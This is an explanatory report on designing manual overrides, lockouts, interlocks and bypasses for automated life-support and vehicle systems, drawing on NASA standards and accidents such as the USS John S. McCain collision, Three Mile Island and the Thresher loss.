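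INTELLiVENT-ASV follows rules that its designers wrote, some based on guidelines for treating injured lungs. ACTiVE therefore provides little evidence about software that learns to choose settings from data. Researchers often assess such software on stored patient records, checking whether patients did better when their doctors chose settings similar to the software's. But doctors choose different settings for sicker patients, which can make poor software choices look good. Stored records also cannot show how a patient would have responded to a setting that nobody used, or what the software would have done next, so a bedside test is needed.

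The FDA guidance gives no specific recommendations for the machine-learning parts of a design. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data, explain how well the data represent the intended patients, and discuss their test plans with the agency.

### Who can override the machine for a sedated patient

A patient awake enough to breathe has some influence over the ventilator. Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT ASV faq troubleshooting quick guide* explains that the program guarantees a minimum amount of ventilation, but the patient can get more by breathing faster. A deeply sedated patient cannot do this or complain of being short of breath.

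The override therefore belongs to the staff at the bedside. Hamilton Medical makes the physician responsible for choosing which settings the software manages and for setting the acceptable ranges and alarm limits. But the nearest trained person may be a nurse or respiratory therapist, who needs permission to act without first finding the physician.

In ACTiVE, ventilation had to start before anyone could ask for consent, so researchers asked a family member or other representative for it within 72 hours. Botta and colleagues specified that a refusal would remove the patient from the study. Representatives had no control over the ventilator, which only the clinical staff could change.

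Hamilton Medical judges the system's remaining risks acceptable partly because a qualified professional is always available to step in at the bedside. A hospital that used the automation to justify keeping fewer staff nearby would weaken that argument, even if the software worked as before.

A sleeping crew is like a sedated patient, except that there may be no one awake to watch over them. Ground controllers can do the nurse's job for a crew in Earth orbit, but near Mars, either one crew member must stay awake or the limits and fallback must protect everyone until an alarm wakes someone.

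## Designing a manual override that works

A manual override lets a crew member replace the software's command with their own when the software is doing the wrong thing. The term "override" covers four different actions, and equipment that allows one may not allow the others.

### Four kinds of override

| Override | Example with the habitat's scrubber | Equipment it needs | What the person must know | Time it takes |
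|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto one action | Stop the software from starting the standby unit | A button or command that works before the action begins | What the software is about to do, when and why | Must fit within the veto period, including time to wake up |
| Change a target | Ask for 1.5 mmHg of carbon dioxide instead of 2 | Working software, sensors and valves | The current reading and the range the scrubber can reach | Seconds to enter, hours to take full effect |
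| Take over a function | Decide when the absorbent beds switch over, and set the fan and heaters | A separate command for each valve, fan and heater | Valve positions, temperatures and airflow, as well as the gas level | Regular attention for as long as the person has control |
| Cut the automation out | Disconnect the controller and run the scrubber from a switch panel | A physical switch, and wiring that bypasses the controller | The same readings, from instruments that work without the controller | Seconds to disconnect, then regular attention, and longer to restore |

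After a veto, the software is still in control and may propose the same action again a minute later. Changing a target also depends on the software, so a new target has no effect if the program has crashed.

Someone who takes over one function has to know what the other functions are doing. In 2013 the pilot of Asiana Flight 214 switched off the autopilot while approaching San Francisco and flew by hand. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, he believed that the automatic throttle would still prevent a dangerous loss of speed. But the engines were idling, and both pilots missed the rapid drop in airspeed before the crash.

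Cutting out the automation prevents new commands but does not undo earlier ones. Before a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, its automatic trim system repeatedly pushed the nose down. Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary* describes how the crew used the cutout switches, which stopped the system but left the aircraft out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight data later showed the switches back in their normal position, and the system pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots' last trim inputs.

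### NASA's rule and its exception

NASA-STD-8719.29, the same 2023 standard that calls for automatic launch aborts, also requires that the crew be able to override high-level software manually, provided that the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event." A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or that destroys a major part of the spacecraft and could kill or permanently disable someone. NASA's examples of high-level actions are starting an abort, changing the configuration and changing the mode.

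The exception exists because taking control can itself do harm. *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a cruise ship whose second officer thought it was turning too fast. He switched off the automatic steering and steered by hand. The ship leaned about 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

But if designers give the crew poor manual controls, the change to manual becomes dangerous, and the designers can then claim the exception. NASA's explanatory note adds that the change must be "feasible", which also depends on what the designers chose to build. The rule does not cover the danger of leaving the software in charge. If faulty software is about to kill the crew, even a risky change to manual may be the better choice.

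A program that uses the exception must still protect the crew in another way, because two other requirements apply. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control any system where doing so would prevent a catastrophic event, and the spacecraft must have some means of limiting the harm from dangerous software. NASA also has the program agree with the agency's Technical Authorities on how to meet the override rule and document the result. These authorities oversee safety independently and have separate funding.

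Designers can test a claim to the exception with a simple calculation:

change during handover = rate of change × time without control

If a clumsy handover stopped the habitat's scrubber for ten minutes, carbon dioxide would rise by about 0.1 mmHg. If a cabin had a 1-square-centimeter hole and its gas supply valve stayed shut for 30 seconds while the crew took control of it, pressure would fall by about 0.6 kPa. Neither change would be close to catastrophic, so the exception should not apply to these functions. It might apply to a capsule pulling away from a failing rocket, where a few seconds without control could be fatal. Reviewers should accept the exception only for a named action in a named phase of the mission, and only after the designers have tried to make the handover safer.

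NASA expected to revise the 2023 edition of the standard, which only transferred requirements from an older document. It set aside many of its experts' comments for a later revision, but its list of human-rating documents still gives the 2023 edition.

For new systems on missions beyond low Earth orbit, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) repeats the override rule and its exception almost word for word. It also requires that alarms about critical faults reach the crew anywhere in the habitat, and quickly enough for the particular fault. Without such alarms, crew members away from the override panel might not know they need to use it.

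### Why a menu of choices is not manual control

NASA defines "override" broadly, as taking precedence over a system's control functions. A button that cancels an automatic abort could meet that definition without giving the crew any way to fly the spacecraft. The standard therefore separately requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points).

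Under this requirement, choosing among the guidance software's options does not count as manual control. Suppose a lander's navigation system has the wrong altitude. The software offers three landing sites and calculates the path to each from that altitude. The error remains whichever site the crew chooses, and the safest site may not be on the list.

At a minimum, NASA wants the crew to be able to bypass the guidance software and command the flight control system directly, so that they can fly any path the spacecraft is capable of. This bypass does not help if the flight control system itself has failed. NASA considers an independent flight control system the most robust solution because it also bypasses failures in navigation and the main flight controls.

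The requirement does not apply to roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch if stress and heating limits are so tight that the crew could only follow the guidance. It also does not apply when the spacecraft cannot be steered, as when a capsule hangs under parachutes.

The requirement includes displays because a pilot who cannot see the spacecraft's position and motion cannot steer it safely. NASA lists instruments, video and windows as examples, and expects the program to test in a cockpit whether they are adequate.

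The controls must also be easy enough to use. Test pilots rate this on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (easy to fly) to 10 (uncontrollable). NASA requires a rating of 1 to 3 when nothing has failed. Without a rule like this, a designer could provide full manual control that no crew could manage. NASA may accept worse ratings for difficult maneuvers or after failures that degrade the flight controls. But crews are most likely to take over after a failure, so designers should test the controls with the failures that would prompt a takeover.

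NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in March 2026 that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the company's lunar lander was meeting the manual control requirement. According to *NASA audit exposes gaps in Artemis lunar lander safety testing* (2026), SpaceX had committed to the requirement, but NASA's tracking showed the risk getting worse. Blue Origin, which is building a second lander, did not yet have a design for manual control.

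Life-support software can limit a crew in the same way. For example, it might offer only "restart the main scrubber," "start the standby" and "wait," which could all depend on the same faulty sensor. Manual control requires that the crew can set the fan, valves and heaters directly and see the effect on a separate instrument. Designers could replace the pilots' rating with a practical test, such as whether a tired crew member can keep carbon dioxide within limits for an hour while doing another task.

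### The USS John S. McCain collision

A working override may still go unused. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The McCain's crew could steer from several stations, much as a habitat's crew and ground staff can command the same scrubber from different places.

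The captain had decided that one person should steer while another controlled the engines from the next station, called the lee helm. The crew meant to transfer only the engine controls. According to the NTSB report, quoted in Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*, control of steering also moved to the lee helm at 05:20:39. The helmsman's wheel stopped working and he reported a loss of steering, although the steering worked throughout from another station.

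This could happen because the ship was in backup manual mode, in which any station could take the steering without an acknowledgment from the station that had it. In the computer-assisted modes, two people had to act before steering moved from one station to another. Paradies (2017) quotes the Navy's report, which describes a standing offer of control at all the other stations.

The Navy's written guidance made a computer-assisted mode the normal one. The captain told investigators that his crew was "more comfortable" in backup manual, which he considered a more direct connection to the steering. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) adds that backup manual was common on similar ships. The crew chose less automation to feel more in control, but this removed a safeguard against accidentally losing control.

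Transferring steering moved the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it 3 degrees to the right to stay on course. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the center and the ship began turning left. The crew then ordered a lower speed, but the throttles were no longer linked, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left engine, which tightened the turn.

A third station at the back of the ship later took over the steering. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* explains that the person there did not know the station's rudder setting was already at 33 degrees left. The rudder swung hard left as soon as the station gained control. Steering moved back and forth between the bridge and this station over 26 seconds, and the bridge regained it less than a minute before the collision.

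The bridge had a large red button, marked as an emergency override to manual, that would have returned steering to the main helm. The NTSB found that pressing it when the helmsman reported the problem would have restored control and probably avoided the collision, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker.

Nobody pressed the button, although doing so was the first step in the emergency procedure. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* summarizes the NTSB's interviews about why. The helmsman thought the button would send steering to the back of the ship. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, skipped the step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual, but the transfer to the lee helm had also switched the steering to a computer-assisted mode.

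The button's name may have contributed to her mistake. "Override to manual" describes a mode, so someone who thinks the system is already in manual has no reason to press the button. A label such as "steer from here" would describe the result the crew wanted, whatever mode they thought they were in.

A better label might not have been enough. The NTSB found that the touch-screen controls made errors more likely, but it gave the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. The ship's procedures did not explain how to transfer steering between stations, and its training standard did not require sailors to show that they could do it. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24.

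The NTSB recommended that the Navy keep these destroyers in computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, write proper transfer procedures and require sailors to demonstrate them. The Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens with mechanical controls. *Design of computerized system contributed to the death of ten USN sailors* (2019), a blog post about the report, suggests making each wheel and throttle move to match the commands in effect, as the controls of some aircraft do. Crew members could then see and feel when someone else was steering.

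An override can also work but come too late. In 2023 the rudder of a cargo ship in the Houston Ship Channel swung hard left when the crew transferred steering to the center of the bridge. An officer repeatedly pressed the ordinary transfer button without success. According to Insurance Journal's *NTSB: Steering Control System Failure Led to Collision in Houston Ship Channel* (2025), the master regained control with the emergency override after about a minute, too late to avoid hitting a moored ship. A habitat's time budget should include the time people spend trying the ordinary controls before turning to the override.

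### Asking permission to work on a water system

On the McCain, any station could take the steering at any moment. Researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center tried a stricter approach with a system that turns wastewater into drinking water. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes software that grants people permission to work on part of the system, so they do not interfere with each other or with the automation.

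The water system had four subsystems, with more than 200 sensors and actuators such as pumps and valves. It usually ran unattended, but people sometimes had to clean, calibrate or replace parts. The researchers distinguished manual actions, such as turning a valve by hand, from mediated actions, in which a person tells the control software what to do. A mediated action fails if the software fails, so it cannot be the last means of override.

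A person who wanted to do one of these jobs went through the following steps:

1. The person requested permission for a specific job.
2. The software worked out which subsystems the job would affect, and how the current pump and valve settings differed from those the job required.
3. It granted permission if nobody else held it for any of the same equipment. Otherwise, it reported the conflict.
4. If the person chose to proceed, the software prepared the system. It asked the person to make any adjustments it could not make itself, and to confirm each one, because it usually had no sensors on hand-operated equipment.
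5. The person did the job and then released the permission.

Each permission covered a whole subsystem. A job that affected more than one subsystem required permission for the entire water system, and nobody else could then hold permission for any part of it. Two people could clean separate subsystems at once, but replacing a filter membrane blocked everyone else because the neighboring subsystems had to go into standby. The researchers acknowledged that this was stricter than necessary, but they lacked detailed models of how each job affected the equipment.

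The software could also suspend part of the automation while leaving the rest on. One subsystem used microbes to clean the water, and a film of them slowly narrowed its tubes. The control software regularly loosened the film with a burst of air, but eventually someone had to do it by hand. The manual work could push the pressure outside its normal range and trigger an automatic shutdown, which would interrupt the maintenance. Before the job, the software made sure that water was flowing and suspended those shutdowns.

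The researchers worried that in an emergency, someone calibrating a sensor could hold permission that another person urgently needed for a repair. They called a lockout on critical life support "particularly troubling." They were still building an override for denied requests and rules for notifying the people it would affect. In the meantime, denials worked mainly as warnings. Actions taken through the system had some password protection, but anyone could walk up to the equipment and switch off a pump.

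The software supported only four jobs, and Martin and colleagues did not measure how many conflicts it prevented. The automation also did not have to request permission, so a person could unknowingly interrupt it during a critical operation. The researchers planned to change this by letting the automation hold its own permissions.

Neither the McCain's arrangement nor a strict permission system is good enough for a habitat. If the current holder must always agree to a transfer, an unconscious crew member can stop anyone else from taking control. Ordinary transfers should need two people, one to offer control and one to accept it. In an emergency, one person should be able to take control without agreement, and an alert should sound at every other station.

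### A checklist for the scrubber

The habitat's crew should be able to run the scrubber by hand if its controller fails. Their override needs to meet five conditions:

1. The manual path is independent of the automation. A switch panel should operate the fan, valves and heaters through its own wiring and power supply. NASA warns that backup systems can fail together if all their power runs through a single conduit and something cuts it. The crew also needs a battery-powered carbon dioxide meter, since the controller's sensor may be the part that failed. A separate temperature cutoff should keep working in manual, in case a heater sticks on as one did on the space station in 2009.

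2. The crew can see the current state of the equipment. The panel should show each valve's measured position, which may differ from the last command if the valve has stuck. It should also show airflow, heater temperatures and which bed is absorbing carbon dioxide. If a hand-operated valve has no sensor, whoever moves it should record its position for the next person.

3. Everyone can tell who has control. Every panel, including the display on the ground, should show whether the crew, the ground or the software controls each scrubber. A button marked "control from here" should give the crew control in an emergency. If the habitat is near Mars, the display on Earth may be 22 minutes out of date, so a command from Earth should take effect only if the ground still has control when the command arrives.

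4. The transfer is smooth. If the fan is running at 80 percent and the manual knob points to zero, taking control will stop the fan. The rudder setting at the back of the McCain caused this kind of jolt. Designers can use a motorized knob that follows the fan's speed, or have the manual controls start from the current settings and change only when someone moves them.

5. The return to automatic is safe. Before returning control, the crew should compare the controller's sensor with the portable meter, check the valve positions and restore any automatic shutdowns they suspended. The scrubber should not switch back by itself, since someone may have their hands in it.

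The last condition also affects the controller's design. Many controllers respond to the total error over time as well as to the current reading. Suppose the crew runs the scrubber by hand for three hours at 4 mmHg while the controller's target is still 2. If the controller keeps adding up the error, it may run the fan and heaters at full power as soon as it regains control, and keep them there after the air is clean. Engineers call this integral windup and can prevent it by making the controller follow the manual settings while a person is in charge.

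Someone should then watch the carbon dioxide level for about an hour after the switch, as they would after a repair.

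## Deciding when the machine may refuse a human command

A manual override protects the crew from faulty automation, but some equipment also has to protect the crew from their own mistakes. A tired astronaut may press the wrong button, or give the wrong order because a gauge is misleading. Designers can prevent some of the resulting accidents with a lockout, which makes the machine refuse certain commands, but a lockout can also block a correct command.

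### Ways to resist a command

| Safeguard | What happens when someone gives a command | Example in the four-person habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | The machine blocks the command until a stated condition holds | A valve that vents a compartment to space stays shut unless the compartment's hatch is closed |
| Soft limit | The machine asks for confirmation, then obeys | The software questions a carbon dioxide target of 5 mmHg |
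| Hard limit | The machine rejects any value beyond a fixed boundary | The software rejects a scrubber heater setting above the maker's maximum |
| Timed delay | The machine announces the command and carries it out later, unless someone cancels it | The oxygen supply shuts off two minutes after the order |
| Bypass | The machine stops applying one of its other safeguards, usually for a limited time | A crew member suspends an automatic shutdown during maintenance |

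An interlock needs a sensor to tell whether its condition holds. If the sensor fails, the interlock may block a safe command or allow a dangerous one. A hard limit on a setting checks only the number someone enters, so it works without sensors. But it still applies in emergencies that its designers did not foresee.

### Tolerating one slip

NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator, including ground controllers as well as crew, without a catastrophic event. Designers must verify this tolerance with a human error analysis, which identifies the mistakes people could make and their effects. The analysis may show that some hazards need protection against two or more inadvertent actions.

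The spacecraft must also tolerate an inadvertent action after any single system failure, which is much harder. Suppose a crew member can put out a fire by venting a compartment to space. To open the vent valve, they turn a switch to "arm" and then press "open." Normally, pressing "open" by accident does nothing. But if the switch has failed in the armed position, the same press lets the air out of the compartment.

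The valve therefore needs a third barrier, such as the hatch interlock in the table, that still works after both the failure and the slip. The interlock should not share wiring or power with the arming switch. It also has to account for anyone inside the compartment, since closing the hatch would protect only the people outside.

For less dangerous commands, it may be enough to make a slip obvious. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes the 1972 crash of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner in Florida. The crew was investigating a faulty landing gear light and did not notice that someone had accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. The aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. Most autopilots now give an alert when they disconnect, and some continue the alert until the pilot repeats the disconnect command. The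 pilot still gets control immediately, but is much less likely to take it without noticing.

NASA's rule is compatible with its requirement that the crew be able to override high-level software, because a dangerous command can be difficult to give by accident but still possible to give on purpose. The rule offers less protection against someone who has misunderstood the situation and gives the wrong command deliberately, because that person will also turn the arming switch.

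### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the normal supply of water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed.

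Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started high-pressure injection, which pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor. The operators stopped one pump about two and a half minutes later and a second pump after another six minutes. They soon restarted injection, but for long periods they kept it off or at a greatly reduced flow.

The operators were relying on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The level was high, so they thought the whole system was filling with water, but steam had formed elsewhere and the reactor was losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. Investigators later concluded that full injection of cooling water would have prevented the damage, even with the relief valve stuck open.

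Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, argues that the operators followed their training. He was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open after a similar loss of water. Operators there also cut back the injection because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and they isolated the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers who studied the event recognized the danger, but nobody sent clear instructions to other plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

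Within four weeks of the accident, regulators had written three versions of a rule about overriding automatic safety equipment:

- On 1 April, the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979) told plants of the same make to ensure that operators did not override it "without sufficient cause."
- On 5 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) removed the exception, so operators were not to override it at all.
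- On 21 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) allowed an override if continued operation would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel.

The first version relied on the operators' judgment, which had just failed. The second could have forced them to keep injecting water when it was dangerous, since cold water at high pressure can crack a hot steel vessel. The third was better because it gave a reason to stop.

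The NRC also allowed operators to stop high-pressure injection only in two cases. In the first, both low-pressure pumps were delivering enough water and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes. In the second, the injection had run for 20 minutes and operators had confirmed that the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. If that margin later disappeared, they had to restart the injection.

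The NRC put these conditions in procedures and training, but designers could also build them into an interlock. On the day of the accident, such an interlock would have refused the first command to stop a pump because injection had been running for less than three minutes. It would have refused the second because water in the reactor system had already begun to boil, so there was no 50-degree margin. The interlock would have used temperature and pressure, not the misleading pressurizer level.

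### When people need to act without the sensors

Some plants build refusal into the equipment. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes a Swedish nuclear plant where operators could not intervene in most automatic safety functions. They had some control over the valves that isolate the reactor, but only when sensor readings met certain conditions.

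An accident can also disable the sensors. In July 2006 a short circuit outside the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden damaged its backup power supplies. Two of the four emergency diesel generators did not connect automatically, and the control room lost signals from the reactor, including the positions of the control rods. After 22 minutes, operators connected the two generators by hand. An interlock that required a full set of reactor readings before accepting this command could have stopped them from restoring those readings.

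At Vandellòs in Spain in 1989, a turbine fire destroyed electrical cables and the compressed-air pipes that operated many of the valves. The valves also had handwheels, so workers could adjust them and restore cooling. Lackman and Söderlund chose these two events because people had saved the situation, so the events do not show how often people manage to do so. Accident reports have the opposite bias, because when people intervene successfully, there is often no accident to report.

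### Steam isolation on USS Thresher

The US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a deep-dive test on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Accounts agree that the reactor shut down and the submarine lost its main propulsion. The response to a shutdown included cutting off steam to the engine room, to protect the reactor from the rapid cooling that drawing steam would cause. This also stopped the turbines that drove the propeller when the crew needed them to reach the surface.

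Accounts differ on how the steam was cut off. *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (Yurso, 2017) says the main steam valves closed automatically. A U.S. Naval Institute article based on the Navy's inquiry attributes the loss of steam to the shutdown procedure. If Yurso is right, the crew would have had to reach the valves and open them by hand, as well as decide to break the rules for protecting the reactor.

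According to Yurso, a normal reactor restart took seven to ten minutes. *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, an analysis of underwater sound recordings, places the reactor shutdown at 9:11 a.m. and the hull's collapse just over seven minutes later. Even a seven-minute restart would have left only seconds to stop the submarine from sinking.

Steam from the reactor's remaining heat would have been available sooner. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, testified that this heat could have produced enough steam to bring a submarine to the surface. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, Rickover had approved an emergency procedure for using it on the missile submarine George Washington, but not on Thresher. Yurso adds that later tests showed Thresher's type of reactor could have supplied steam for more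 than 20 minutes after a shutdown without damage.

The Navy's court of inquiry also thought that using the turbines for longer could have saved the submarine. The Naval Submarine League quotes the court's opinion that Thresher could then have surfaced after any pipe rupture except one, whose description is classified.

The cause of the shutdown is still disputed. The court thought that a broken pipe had probably flooded the engine room and caused an electrical failure that shut down the reactor. According to the acoustic analysis, the electrical failure came first and no flooding occurred before the hull collapsed. The Daily Herald reports that the Navy stands by the court's conclusions.

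On either account, cutting off the steam removed one of the crew's best chances of recovery, though steam alone might not have saved them. Under the court's explanation, water was entering the submarine, and ice had blocked the system that should have blown water out of its ballast tanks. If there was no major flood, the submarine may have been only about 20,000 pounds (9 metric tons) too heavy, and propulsion would probably have had a better chance of saving it. After the disaster, the Navy approved the emergency steam procedure for all its nuclear submarines.

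### Fire-suppressant gas on Nerpa

On 8 November 2008, the Russian submarine Nerpa was on sea trials in the Sea of Japan when its fire-suppression system released gas into occupied compartments, although there was no fire. Twenty people died, most of them civilians. More than 200 people were on board, well over the submarine's normal crew.

Investigators accused a sailor of setting off the system without permission. A jury acquitted him and the captain in 2011, and prosecutors challenged the verdict. Critics of the official explanation questioned the control system, and the Russian press reported that the gas contained a toxic substitute for the specified chemical. The release and the deaths are established, but it is unclear what part, if any, the sailor, faulty equipment or contaminated gas played.

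A system that can kill people after one mistaken command or one fault would not meet NASA's standard. Breathing masks would not solve this, because NASA does not count emergency equipment toward the required failure tolerance. But an interlock that releases fire-suppression gas only into an empty compartment could also lead to deaths if a fire trapped someone and threatened everyone else. A short delay with a loud alarm would give people time to leave or put on masks, and let someone cancel a mistaken release.

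### Comparing the two possible mistakes

Automation that refused the operators' commands at Three Mile Island would have protected the core, but on Thresher, protecting the reactor made it harder to save the crew. Designers can use a simple calculation to compare cases like these.

Let p be the chance that the person is right when the person and the machine disagree. If the machine always obeys, it causes harm when the person is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from obeying a mistaken command. If the machine refuses, the expected loss is p times the loss from refusing a correct command. Refusal is better when

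(1 − p) × loss from obeying a mistaken command > p × loss from refusing a correct one

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives the threshold:

| Chance that the person is right (p) | Refuse if obeying a mistaken command would be |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than one ninth as bad as refusing a correct one |
| 0.5 | Worse than refusing a correct one |
| 0.9 | More than nine times as bad as refusing a correct one |

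Suppose the commander orders the software to vent a burning compartment, but a motion sensor indicates that someone is inside. If someone is inside, venting will kill that person. If the compartment is empty and the software refuses, assume that the fire has a 50 percent chance of killing all four people, an expected loss of two lives. Refusal is then better only if p, the probability that the compartment is empty, is below one third. If the commander can see all three crewmates, the compartment is almost certainly empty, so the software should obey. If the commander has not heard from one of them, p may be much lower.

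The value of p is not the same as how often the person is right in general. Suppose a person is right in 99 percent of cases and a machine in 99.9 percent, their errors are independent, and each has to choose between the same two answers. When they disagree, one of them must be right:

p = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The person is usually right, but the machine would be right in most disagreements. If a damaged sensor reduced the machine's accuracy to 90 percent, the probability that the person is right in a disagreement would rise to about 0.92. A lockout that makes sense with working sensors can therefore be dangerous after one fails. A refusal should be easier to override when the machine's sensors disagree or stop reporting.

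The abstract of *Human versus automation in responding to failures* describes a more detailed method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method uses how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the chance of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones. For a rare emergency, designers will have to estimate many of these numbers, but they can try a range of plausible values to see whether the decision changes. In the burning-compartment example, the software should obey whether p is 0.5 or 0.95, so the designers do not need a precise estimate of it.

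### Blocking a lane change

Inagaki and Sheridan analyzed a similar choice in driving. A driver starts to change lanes while a faster car is approaching from behind in the next lane. The computer can sound a warning, make the steering wheel harder to turn, or block the maneuver completely. They call the second option soft protection and the third hard protection.

The computer first has to detect that the driver intends to change lanes, and then judge whether it is safe. If errors in these two steps are independent, the chance of preventing an accident is

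chance of detecting the lane change × chance of recognizing the danger × chance that the driver stops

With hard protection, the last number is 1 because the driver has no choice. Hard protection therefore prevents at least as many accidents as the other options, even if the computer sometimes makes mistakes. All three options are equally likely to interfere with a safe lane change, but a driver who can ignore a false warning or push through a stiff wheel cannot get past a false block.

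The numbers in this example are invented. The computer detects 95 percent of attempted lane changes. It recognizes 95 percent of the dangerous ones and mistakes 2 percent of the safe ones for dangerous. When a lane change is dangerous, drivers stop after 80 percent of warnings and 90 percent of the times the steering wheel stiffens. One attempted lane change in 100 is dangerous.

| For every 10,000 attempted lane changes | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
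|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous lane changes prevented, out of 100 | 72 | 81 | 90 |
| Safe lane changes the computer objects to | 188 | 188 | 188 |
| Safe lane changes the driver cannot make | 0 | 0 | 188 |

The last row assumes that drivers always persist when they are right. Even with this fairly accurate computer, the driver is right in about two thirds of disagreements, because dangerous lane changes are rare. By the expected-loss rule, blocking is better than doing nothing if a dangerous lane change is more than about twice as bad as blocking a safe one. But compared with soft protection, hard protection prevents only nine more dangerous lane changes and blocks 188 safe ones. To justify choosing hard protection over soft, a dangerous lane change would have to be about 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

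Missing a chance to change lanes usually does little harm, so hard protection might be justified on an ordinary drive. It would be much harder to justify if the driver was swerving to avoid a person in the road.

Inagaki and Sheridan also cite driving-simulator experiments in which the computer made no errors. Drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to let the computer block their lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They favor letting people take authority back, as soft protection does.

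A car's computer could give fewer false warnings about a driver's commands by waiting for more evidence, but the driver would then have less time to respond. A habitat's crew usually has more time, so the habitat's software can show the reason for a warning and still let someone proceed with the command.

### What confirmation and a second person add

Asking crew members to confirm a command is most useful for catching slips. If a crew member selects the wrong valve once in 1,000 commands and notices nine out of ten of these errors when asked to confirm, a wrong command goes through once in 10,000. Crew members will probably notice fewer errors if the question is a routine "Are you sure?", because people get used to answering yes.

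Asking operators to confirm a command helps much less when they are acting on a mistaken belief. The operators at Three Mile Island meant to stop the pumps and would probably have confirmed the command. A better prompt would have shown the evidence against stopping them, such as "Water in the reactor is close to boiling. Stop injection?"

A second person can catch a mistaken belief if they have different information. When one person gives a wrong command in one of every 100 emergencies and a second person notices half of these mistakes, the error rate falls to one in 200. If the second person were equally accurate and made errors independently, it would fall to one in 10,000. People who look at the same faulty display are unlikely to come close to that rate, so the second person should check another instrument before hearing the first person's explanation.

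The time this takes depends on where the second person is:

| Check | Assumed delay | Carbon dioxide rise with no scrubber | Pressure lost through a 1-square-centimeter hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm on the same panel | 5 seconds | Almost none | 0.1 kPa |
| Ask someone awake in the habitat | 1 minute | 0.01 mmHg | 1 kPa |
| Wake another crew member | 3 to 10 minutes | 0.04 to 0.12 mmHg | 4 to 11 kPa |
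| Ask Earth from near Mars, at the greatest distance | 45 minutes | 0.5 mmHg | 42 kPa |

After a scrubber failure, there is time to get a second opinion, even from Earth. During a leak, there may be time to ask someone nearby but not to wait for someone to wake up. The second person may also be unavailable or wrongly object to a good command. As with an emergency transfer of control, one person should therefore be able to give a lifesaving command alone, after a short delay.

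### Managing a bypass

People sometimes have to disable a safeguard to test or repair equipment, but they may forget to restore it. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps for the steam generators started within 30 seconds, but someone had left valves closed on both supply lines. No water got through until operators opened them eight minutes into the accident.

The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* required plants of the same make to lock such valves in the correct position or control them in an equally positive way. Before taking safety equipment out of service, staff had to inspect its backup and verify that it would work. They had to test the equipment when they returned it to service, and notify the operators of both the removal and the return.

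The bulletin also set deadlines. If only one of the two emergency supply lines was available, the plant had 72 hours to restore the other, then 12 hours to switch to a different method of cooling. If neither was available, operators had to stop the nuclear reaction within an hour.

A habitat needs similar rules about who may authorize a bypass. The person doing the work should request it, and someone else should check that the backup works before approving it. In Earth orbit, a ground controller could be the approver. Near Mars, the commander should approve it, or another crew member if the commander is doing the work. Nobody should be able to bypass a safeguard and its backup at the same time during routine maintenance.

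Every control station should show which safeguard is off, who turned it off and why, and when the bypass expires. The valve positions it shows should be measured, as on the scrubber's manual panel.

How long a bypass lasts should depend on how quickly harm could develop. If a crew member suspends the carbon dioxide alarm to calibrate its sensor, the bypass might last an hour, because the gas would take longer than that to reach its normal limit if the scrubber failed. The alarm can then come back on automatically. But if a bypass keeps a fan or heater from starting, the software should sound an alert when the bypass expires and wait for a person to confirm that it is safe to restart.

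Setting a deadline for ending a bypass greatly reduces the risk. If a crew needs a safeguard once a year on average, at random times, there is about a 0.8 percent chance of needing it during a 72-hour bypass. If someone forgets to end the bypass and it lasts six months, the chance is about 39 percent.

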